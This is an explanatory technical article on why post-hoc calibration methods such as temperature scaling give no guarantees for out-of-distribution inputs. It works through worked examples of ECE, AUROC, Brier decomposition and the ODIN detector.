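# Limits of post-hoc calibration methods for out-of-distribution inputs

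## Background: confidence, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Post-hoc calibration methods correct a classifier's probabilities after training. A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list and attaches a probability to its answer. In neural networks that probability is often inaccurate. For example, perhaps only 80% of the answers given a probability of 90% are right. The usual correction is a simple function, most often with a single parameter called the temperature, which an engineer fits on held-out labelled data without retraining the network. The held-out data resemble the training data, but the classifier will also receive inputs in use that don't.

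CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, all of them animals or vehicles. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) reports tests of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and then given pictures from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. None of the ten classes fits a house number, but the network must still divide a total probability of 1 among them, so the largest probability is always at least 0.1. It averaged 0.80 on SVHN, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test photographs.

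What does a correction fitted on familiar photographs guarantee about unfamiliar ones, and can the corrected probability at least be used to flag them? If it can't, is the problem the particular calibration map, or the use of a calibrated probability to measure the network's epistemic uncertainty?

### From logits to confidence

A network with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

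$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every $p_k$ positive, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, and the probability of that class is the confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, not on their overall level. For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the confidence is 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −6, −8 and −9, but the confidence is still 0.84 because the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels. A network could in principle give a house number low scores for all ten classes, and the confidence would not show it.

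Increasing or decreasing the differences between the logits changes the confidence. Doubling the three logits raises it to 0.98, and halving them lowers it to 0.63. Temperature scaling adjusts confidence in this way.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the high confidence to the exponential in the softmax function. Small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot, and the probabilities are rarely spread evenly over the classes, even when the input is nonsense. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

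### What calibration asks for

The definition that most of the field works with comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that made temperature scaling popular. Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the predicted class and $\hat P$ for the confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

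If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be right. This condition concerns only the predicted class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls it top-label calibration and treats it as a slightly weaker but more practical version of full calibration, which requires the probabilities of all classes to match observed frequencies.

The probability $\mathbb{P}$ is taken over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration is a property of a network and a distribution together. Suppose a network gives confidence 0.8 both to sharp pictures, where it is always right, and to dim ones, where it is right 60% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated, because 0.8 is its accuracy on the mixture, though not on either kind of picture alone. At a site where every picture is dim, the unchanged network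 still gives confidence 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time.

A perfectly calibrated model can also be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can achieve perfect calibration by returning the overall class frequencies whatever the input. With ten equally common classes, such a model could predict "cat" with 10% confidence for every input.

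No finite test set holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check the definition directly, so in practice one groups predictions of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of its predictions that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is its average confidence. The following example uses an invented test set of 1,000 predictions in three groups.

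| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| below 0.6 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The ECE is 0.030 + 0.024 + 0.002 = 0.056. The gap between overall confidence (0.861) and overall accuracy (0.809) is slightly smaller, at 0.052, because the bottom group's underconfidence offsets a little of the overconfidence in the groups above it. The ECE uses the absolute value of each group's gap, so the groups can't offset each other.

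The ECE depends on how predictions are grouped. Guo and colleagues cut the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, while Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, used 15 groups with equal numbers of predictions. They measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The Vision Transformer, an older design, had a lower ECE of 0.038 despite being less accurate (81.8% against 86.2%). The ECE also has no sign, so it does not show whether a network is overconfident, as those of 2017 tended to be, or underconfident, as ConvNeXt is on familiar images.

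### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training and validation data. Ovadia and colleagues test two kinds separately. A shifted input, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, still belongs to one of the known classes, while a new-class input, such as the house number, belongs to none of them.

Terminology varies across the literature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "covariate shift" and "semantic shift". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for detection methods, reserves "OOD" for new classes and counts a blurry photo of a known class, such as a dog, as in-distribution.

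On shifted inputs, the network should still make predictions, but its confidence should fall along with its accuracy. If blur reduces accuracy from 90% to 60%, average confidence should also drop to about 60%, so that users can decide whether 60% is good enough. Flagging every blurred image would often be wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of medical images from a different hospital, where one may well want a model that handles the change rather than just reporting it.

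When an input belongs to a class outside the model's label set, every label the model can assign is wrong, so the system should flag the input or decline to classify it. Lowering the model's confidence helps only if a later step acts on the lower confidence.

Calibration error makes sense only where a right label exists. If every answer on the house numbers were counted as an error, accuracy would be zero in every group and the ECE would equal the average confidence, 0.80. Even a network that spread its probability evenly, the most cautious output a ten-class softmax can give, would have an ECE of 0.10. For new-class inputs, Ovadia and colleagues instead report histograms of the confidence and of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes.

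### How researchers score detection

The standard approach to new-class inputs treats flagging them as a separate yes-or-no problem. A detector computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, and the detector flags any input whose confidence falls below the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, and in 2025 Li and colleagues found it was still highly competitive with more elaborate scores.

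A strict threshold catches more OOD inputs and raises more false alarms on ordinary ones. To compare scores without settling on a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, but the area has a simpler reading as a probability. For a score $s$ that is higher on more familiar inputs, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as

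$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\{s(X_{\text{in}}) > s(X_{\text{out}})\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\{s(X_{\text{in}}) = s(X_{\text{out}})\},$$

where $X_{\text{in}}$ is a random in-distribution input and $X_{\text{out}}$ a random OOD one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Suppose three ordinary photographs get confidences 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar inputs, images of house numbers, get 0.90 and 0.60. The photograph has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar inputs is 5/6, or about 83%. Squaring all five confidences would ruin any calibration they had, because calibration depends on their values, but it would not change the AUROC, which depends only on how they rank familiar inputs against unfamiliar ones.

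In real data too, a classifier can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and still mostly give them lower confidence than familiar ones. The digit classifier gave the noise images an average confidence of 91%, but it was usually even more confident on genuine digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for separating the two groups by confidence.

However, AUROC can make a detector look better than it is in use, because anyone who deploys one has to pick a threshold. It is usually reported alongside the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95). *In or Out?* (2023) defines this as the fraction of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. For the CIFAR-10 network and the house numbers, the AUROC was 85%, but the detector still accepted 78% of the house numbers at that threshold.

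Other networks do better on the same pair of datasets. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports 92% and 60%, again with plain confidence as the score. Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 above 60% for confidence and similar scores across 14 models trained on ImageNet.

FPR@95 figures are not always comparable between papers, because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential detection paper, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs and the rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. The AUROC is the same under both conventions. All FPR@95 figures here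 treat in-distribution inputs as positive.

The choice of OOD inputs matters at least as much. With confidence as the score and ImageNet as the familiar data, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 85% on their easier OOD datasets and 76% on the harder ones. If a detector has been trained on examples of OOD data, its AUROC can greatly overstate how well it detects other kinds. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear detector on the internal features of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The detector averaged 94.5% on new images from an OOD dataset that had supplied some of its training examples. When they held out that whole dataset and fitted the detector on the others, the average was 74.7%, lower than the 80.8% from a score that used no OOD data. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset.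 An AUROC, like a calibration error, therefore depends on the distributions used to measure it, and a good result on house numbers is weak evidence of performance on other OOD inputs.

Even with well-chosen test data, thresholding confidence does not distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain no matter how much training data there was, because the input does not determine the label. For example, a photograph may be too dark to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it.

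## What a single fitted temperature guarantees

Temperature scaling grew out of a method for support vector machines, an older kind of two-class classifier that scores each input by its position relative to a boundary. The score can be any real number, so it is not a probability. Platt (1999) trained the machine first and then fitted an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, that turns its scores into probabilities. The same step works for a neural network with two classes. If the network gives the positive class a logit $z$, Platt scaling replaces its probability with

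$$q = \sigma(az + c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ and $c$ come from held-out data and the network's weights stay fixed. With $c = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ this is temperature scaling, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The one-parameter form is in fact older than Platt's. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

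For $K$ classes, Guo and colleagues divide every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows, the confidence approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches 0, it approaches 1. The largest logit stays the largest at every temperature, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear map of the logits preserves the predicted class for all inputs. A more flexible correction therefore has to be nonlinear, or it may change some predictions.

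### Fitting the temperature

An engineer runs the frozen network on labelled inputs it was not trained on, and saves the logits $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{iK}$ and the true label $y_i$ for each input $i$. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 25,000 for ImageNet. The engineer then picks the $T$ with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true class. Confident mistakes raise this loss sharply, since an input contributes 0.69 to the average's sum if its true class has probability 0.5, and 6.9 if it has probability 0.001.

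The algebra is easier with $b = 1/T$. For $n$ validation inputs the loss is

$$L(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{b z_{ik}} - b\, z_{i y_i}\Bigr].$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives a weighted average of the input's logits, where the weights are the model's own probabilities at that temperature:

$$L'(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\Bigr].$$

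At the best $b$ the derivative is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}.$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the labels followed the model's probabilities. An overconfident network puts nearly all its probability on the class with the highest logit, but the true class sometimes has a lower one, so the right side starts out too high. Raising $T$ moves probability towards the classes with lower logits until the two sides are equal.

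This is one equation in one unknown, and both sides are averages over the whole validation set. The labels affect only the left side. Two validation sets with the same logits and the same average true-class logit therefore give the same $T$, even if the mistakes fall on quite different inputs. Guo and colleagues derive temperature scaling as the assignment of probabilities to the validation inputs that has the highest total entropy while satisfying this equation. Mattei and Loureiro interpret the equation to mean that, at the fitted temperature, the model's actual average loss equals the average loss expected under its own probabilities.

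Fitting $T$ is easy, with two exceptions. The second derivative of $L$ is the average variance of the logits under the model's probabilities, which can't be negative, so $L$ is convex and a computer can minimise it in a fraction of a second. The first exception is when the network classifies every validation input correctly. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, which pushes all confidences towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro think the most likely cause is a validation set that is too small, and suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or regularising the fit slightly. The second exception is when the true class's logit is, on average, no higher than those of the other classes, in which case no finite $T$ minimises the loss. *SupportCal* (2026) derives this condition for a variant that fits $T$ to target probabilities instead of labels.

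### The results of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering images and text, and it reduced the ECE in 18 of them. The ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. In the remaining case, a news dataset on which the network was already well calibrated, the ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%.

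Guo et al. (2017) were surprised that more flexible corrections did no better than a single temperature. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, learned nearly equal multipliers, so it was close to a single temperature. Matrix scaling, which mixes all the logits linearly, needs 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 25.5% and its error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. They concluded that miscalibration in networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

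That conclusion concerns networks from 2017, tested on images from the same source as the validation images. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test sets share one distribution.

### One temperature, two kinds of input

Consider a network with two classes that gives every validation input a gap of 4 between its two logits. Its confidence is $\sigma(4) = 0.98$, but only 88% of its answers are right. With a constant gap, the condition at the optimum reduces to confidence = accuracy:

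$$\sigma(4/T) = 0.88 \;\Rightarrow\; 4/T = \log\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 1.99 \;\Rightarrow\; T \approx 2.0.$$

After the correction, the network assigns a confidence of 0.88 to each of these inputs and is right 88% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on the validation data.

Suppose an input belongs to neither class and its logits differ by 6. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence from $\sigma(6) = 0.998$ to $\sigma(6/2.0) = 0.95$, which is still higher than the 0.88 of the familiar inputs. It also lowers confidence in real networks. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) shows a CIFAR-100 network that labels a house number "tiger" with 80% confidence, which temperature scaling reduces. But the error rate on familiar inputs determined the size of the reduction. Lowering the example input's confidence to 0.60 would take a temperature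 of about 15, which would give the familiar inputs a confidence of 0.57 despite their accuracy of 88%.

The validation set also determines whether scaling raises or lowers confidence. A network that is underconfident on familiar inputs, like the ConvNeXt model described earlier, needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on every input, including house numbers.

Even on validation data, the fit makes confidence match accuracy only if the network's errors have the right pattern. For two classes, write $d_i$ for the gap between the logits of input $i$ (larger minus smaller), $c_i$ for its corrected confidence, and $r_i$ for 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The condition at the optimum becomes

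$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(r_i - c_i) = 0.$$

Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose half the validation inputs have a logit gap of 2 and half have a gap of 4, and accuracy is 83.1% in both halves. The best temperature is 2, which gives a confidence of 0.731 on the first half and 0.881 on the second. The model is then underconfident by 10 points on the first half and overconfident by 5 on the second, and the ECE is 0.075. Average confidence (0.806) also differs from average accuracy (0.831). Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative, expectation consistency, which picks $T$ to make those two averages equal, but it would still use one temperature to correct both halves.

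### Calibration is an average over whatever arrives

Even a fit that is perfect at every confidence level can leave large errors on part of the data, as with the sharp and dim pictures earlier, and that part can be small. For example, 1,000 validation inputs might all get a confidence of 0.90, with the network 95% accurate on 900 common inputs and 45% accurate on 100 rare ones. It gets $855 + 45 = 900$ right, so overall accuracy is 90% and calibration is perfect.

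If the two kinds later arrive in equal numbers, accuracy falls to 70% and the calibration error is 20 points. If only the rare kind arrives, the error is 45 points.

A better choice of $T$ would not help, because 0.90 is already the right answer on the original mixture when the engineer knows only an input's confidence. If the rare inputs also have the same logits as the common ones, no function of the logits can separate them. The engineer would need other information about the input, such as which camera took the picture. The usual check for miscalibration, an ECE on held-out data with the same 9-to-1 mixture, would be zero.

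### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The model that always returns the overall class frequencies is calibrated but useless. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, splits into terms that measure calibration and usefulness separately. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model gives to some event and $o_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Group the predictions by probability, so that group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, all with probability $p_m$, and the event happens in a fraction $a_m$ of them. If $\bar a$ is the overall fraction, then

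$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(p_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(a_m - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much outcome rates differ between the groups, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance has a reliability and resolution of 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

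In the example with common and rare inputs, let the event be that the network's answer is right. A second model makes the same predictions but gives the common inputs a confidence of 0.95 and the rare ones 0.45.

| Confidence | Inputs | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for all | original mixture | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | original mixture | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
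| 0.90 for all | rare kind only | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | rare kind only | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated on the original mixture, so ECE doesn't distinguish them. Only the second stays calibrated when the mixture changes, because it separates the two kinds of input.

Post-hoc calibration can't produce that separation. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, defines refinement error as uncertainty minus resolution. A map that acts only on a model's probabilities can never lower this error, and it leaves the error unchanged when different outputs stay different. Temperature scaling keeps them different. For two classes, any reduction it makes in expected log loss therefore comes entirely from better calibration, as *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold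 Queries* (2026) notes.

Calibration maps other than temperature scaling can greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues tried histogram binning, which sorts the validation inputs into ten equal groups by the probability of a given class and replaces that probability with the fraction of the group that belongs to the class. It lowered the ECE by 2.8 points on average, but it also lowered accuracy by 74 points. Each of the 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the images and each group holds 10% of the inputs, so the corrected probability is at most about 1%, even if all of a class's images land in its top group. Many classes then tie for the highest probability. The result is close to predicting the class frequencies for every input, yet it would count as an improvement if methods were ranked by ECE alone.

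### What more flexible maps buy

Researchers have proposed many maps with more freedom than a single temperature. Like temperature scaling, they are global: they apply the same function to every input and use only the network's output. (Some newer methods compute a separate temperature for each input.)

- Vector scaling replaces each logit $z_k$ with $a_k z_k + b_k$, where each class has its own $a_k$ and $b_k$. It can correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs, and it can change the predicted class.
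- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, choosing the steps that minimise the squared error between corrected probability and outcome. It can follow almost any pattern of miscalibration, but it gives all inputs on the same step the same probability. With more than two classes, the usual approach fits one staircase per class and rescales the results to add up to 1.
- Spline calibration fits a smooth curve instead of a staircase, with a penalty on curvature so that it doesn't chase noise.
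- Ensemble temperature scaling averages three sets of probabilities: the temperature-scaled ones, the original ones and a uniform $1/K$. The fit chooses the weights as well as the temperature.

Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020) proposed the last of these in *Mix-n-Match*. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), temperature scaling preserves accuracy and needs little data but can't express many corrections, and they meant the average to add expressiveness while keeping the other two properties. The uniform part also caps confidence at the same level for every input, whether it is a photograph or a house number. With a weight of 0.05 on the uniform part and ten classes, the cap is 0.955.

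Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each with a validation set for fitting and a test set of the same kind. The table gives average reductions for 20 image-classification experiments and, separately, for eight networks on ImageNet. Figures are multiplied by 100, and a negative figure means the method made things worse.

| Map | Brier score, 20 experiments | ECE, 20 experiments | Brier score, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet |
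|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0.32 | 3.20 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 4.06 | 8.58 | 0.42 | 3.84 |
| Vector scaling | 4.83 | 8.52 | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.16 | 7.28 | −1.46 | 0.80 |
| Spline calibration | 4.39 | 7.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Matrix scaling | −10.12 | −4.21 | not tested | not tested |

A single temperature achieves most of the available improvement in calibration. In the 20 experiments, vector scaling lowered the Brier score by a further 0.7 points, partly by correcting some wrong predictions, but it had no advantage with 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, isotonic regression improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score, as histogram binning did to a greater degree. Matrix scaling with carefully chosen penalties on its parameters performed best in the 20 experiments, at 5.17 for the Brier score and 8.87 for the ECE. Inadequate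 regularisation therefore explains at least part of matrix scaling's failure in 2017, and the claim that miscalibration has only one dimension was slightly too strong.

A single temperature can be wrong for other kinds of classifier. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tests five models on a standard dataset for predicting which telephone customers will cancel. Weighting the classes in training gave the tree-based models two-peaked probabilities that temperature scaling could not correct, and isotonic regression did best on four of the five models. On 104 two-class datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that adding an offset to the temperature helped noticeably, and that adding a quadratic term as well helped further once there were enough calibration samples.

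All of these gains are on data like the validation data. On other data, a more flexible method can leave the confidence less constrained. For example, we can correct the earlier network, whose validation inputs all have a gap of 4 and an accuracy of 88%, with $\sigma(a \cdot \text{gap} + c)$. Any $a$ and $c$ with $4a + c = 1.99$ fit the validation data perfectly. But for the input with a gap of 6, $a = 0$ gives a confidence of 0.88, $a = 0.5$ gives 0.95, and $a = 1$ gives 0.98, and the validation data provides no basis for choosing between them. Temperature scaling gives 0.95 only because it sets $c$ to 0 in advance.

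### From the validation set to other inputs

The guarantee can now be stated in steps.

1. The fit chooses one number, $T$, so that two averages over the validation set are equal. Since $T = 1$ was among the options, the loss on the validation set is no higher than it was before.
2. The validation inputs are a random sample from some distribution $P$. With a few thousand of them and only one number to fit, the averages over the sample are close to the averages over $P$.
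3. On new inputs from $P$, the fitted $T$ is therefore close to the best single temperature. If some temperature would make all the network's class probabilities correct on $P$, the fit finds it, given enough data. If none would, the fit finds the one with the lowest loss, and some miscalibration remains.
4. For inputs from another distribution $Q$, steps 1 to 3 imply nothing. A further assumption has to connect $Q$ to $P$.

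A temperature fitted on $P$ also gives calibrated probabilities under $Q$ if two conditions hold. First, the scaled probabilities match the label frequencies under $P$ for every set of logits that occurs under $Q$, not just on average. Second, inputs with the same logits have the same label frequencies under $Q$ as under $P$.

The conclusion fails if either part is dropped. In the example with gaps of 2 and 4, the best temperature for the mixture was 2. It becomes 2.5 if only inputs with a gap of 4 arrive, and 1.3 if only those with a gap of 2 arrive, although accuracy at each gap is unchanged. In the example with common and rare inputs, the temperature was exactly right at the one confidence level that occurred, but the rare inputs had a different accuracy at that level.

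The assumption could be true for shifted inputs. Suppose blur shrinks the gaps between a network's logits, and a blurred photograph with a gap of 1 is as likely to be classified correctly as a sharp but difficult photograph with the same gap. Then the old temperature, if it was exact, still works, and confidence falls along with accuracy. If blur lowers accuracy but leaves the gaps unchanged, the network will be overconfident. We can't tell from the fitting procedure which will happen, so we need to test on labelled blurred photographs. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports a test in which temperature scaling improved calibration on ordinary test data but not on OOD data.

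Engineers still rely on the assumption, sometimes knowingly. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a compact model that makes decisions about computer logs. Its developers withheld some types of log from the calibration data, fitted one temperature on the rest, and applied it to every type. They treat the result as a separate diagnostic and use the uncorrected probabilities as their main measure.

No such assumption is available for inputs from new classes. The condition that defines $T$ compares the logit of the true class with the expected logit under the model's probabilities. A house number shown to a CIFAR-10 network belongs to none of the ten classes, so it has no true-class logit and no temperature can be calibrated for it.

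## Whether changing the temperature helps to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones

A detector can tell house numbers from ordinary photographs if the model gives the house numbers lower confidence, even if the confidence values are incorrect. Whether temperature scaling changes how the images rank by confidence depends on the number of classes.

### With two classes, only the threshold moves

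Let $d$ be the gap between an input's two logits, larger minus smaller. The confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$c(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}} = \sigma(d/T).$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ always increases, and dividing by a positive number keeps gaps in the same order. For any two inputs $i$ and $j$ and any temperature, therefore,

$$c_i(T) > c_j(T) \iff d_i > d_j.$$

The right side does not contain $T$, so the inputs have the same order at every temperature, sorted by their gaps. The AUROC depends only on that order, so it is also the same at every temperature. So is the FPR@95, because its threshold is the point in the order that 95% of familiar inputs clear. The same holds when entropy is the score, since with two classes entropy always falls as the gap grows. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't change how well confidence ranks a network's right answers above its wrong ones.

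In the earlier two-class example, the familiar inputs had a gap of 4, and the unfamiliar input, which came from neither class, had a gap of 6. The unfamiliar input therefore gets the higher confidence at every temperature, so no confidence threshold can flag it without also flagging all the familiar ones.

Temperature scaling does change the threshold needed to flag the same inputs. Suppose an engineer flags every input with confidence below 0.95, which means a gap below 2.94. After scaling with $T = 2$, the threshold that flags exactly the same inputs is $\sigma(2.94/2) = 0.81$. If the engineer keeps 0.95 instead, the detector now flags every gap below 5.89. It will catch more unfamiliar inputs and raise more false alarms, exactly as if the engineer had raised the threshold on the uncorrected confidence to 0.997. The engineer may mistake this for calibration lowering the network's confidence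 specifically on unfamiliar inputs.

Many medical predictions have two outcomes, such as whether a patient will die. In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) tested detectors on networks trained on five tabular datasets, two of them large collections of hospital records. They made unfamiliar inputs by multiplying one variable of a real record by a constant, up to 1,000 for the medical data. A network can be more confident about such a record than about a real one, and in a two-class task no temperature will reverse that order. They also added a term to the score for unusually large activations inside the network, which gives information that the two logits don't contain. This raised the AUROC of plain confidence on these inputs by 45.6% on average.

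### With three or more classes, the order can change

Take two inputs with three logits each, A = (8, 7, 0) and B = (1.8, 0, 0).

| Temperature | Confidence of A | Confidence of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | B |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | B |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | A |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.37 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.3343 | 0.3337 | A |

The order of A and B flips at a temperature of about 1.16. If A is a familiar photograph and B is an unfamiliar image of a house number, a detector gets this pair wrong at $T = 1$ and right at $T = 2$. If A is the house number and B is the photograph, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the detector wrong instead. The softmax function does not determine which case occurs.

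To see why the order changes, write $\Delta_i$ for the amount by which the top logit exceeds logit $i$. The confidence is then

$$c(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq \hat y} e^{-\Delta_i/T}},$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. At a low temperature the exponentials shrink so fast that only the class closest to the top matters. A's runner-up is 1 behind and B's is 1.8 behind, so B gets the higher confidence. At a high temperature every class counts about equally, and the confidence depends on the average gap, which is 4.5 for A and 1.8 for B. With two classes the gap to the runner-up *is* the average gap, so there is nothing to reorder.

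*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* works out the high-temperature case. When $T$ is large compared with the gaps, $e^{-\Delta_i/T}$ is close to $1 - \Delta_i/T + \Delta_i^2/2T^2$. Substituting this into the formula for $K$ classes gives

$$c(T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)},$$

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i, \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i^2.$$

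$U_1$ is the average gap and $U_2$ is the average squared gap, which equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps. Confidence rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$, but the $U_2$ term is multiplied by an extra $1/2T$, so raising the temperature reduces the penalty on inputs with uneven gaps. A's gaps are 1 and 8, with a variance of 12.25, while B's are equal.

The paper's measurements on CIFAR-10 networks suggest that familiar images tend to resemble A. Their top logit was further above the rest on average, and among images with the same $U_1$, familiar ones had the larger $U_2$. In one example, a photograph of a dog got a high logit for "dog", one nearly as high for "cat", and much lower ones for the vehicles. An image from outside the ten classes got one high logit and nine that were close together. A network that has learned that dogs resemble cats but not trucks will produce uneven gaps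 between the top logit and the others when shown a dog, and at $T = 1$ this unevenness lowers the softmax confidence.

Whether changing the temperature helps depends on the network and dataset. In one case, the network had learned 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and the unfamiliar images came from the other 20. Its outputs for an apple (a known class) and a red pepper (a new one) were very similar.

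### ODIN's temperature of 1,000

The same paper introduces ODIN, a detector based on this analysis. ODIN first changes each image very slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, then divides the logits by a large temperature. The change to the image tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which widens the difference in confidence between them.

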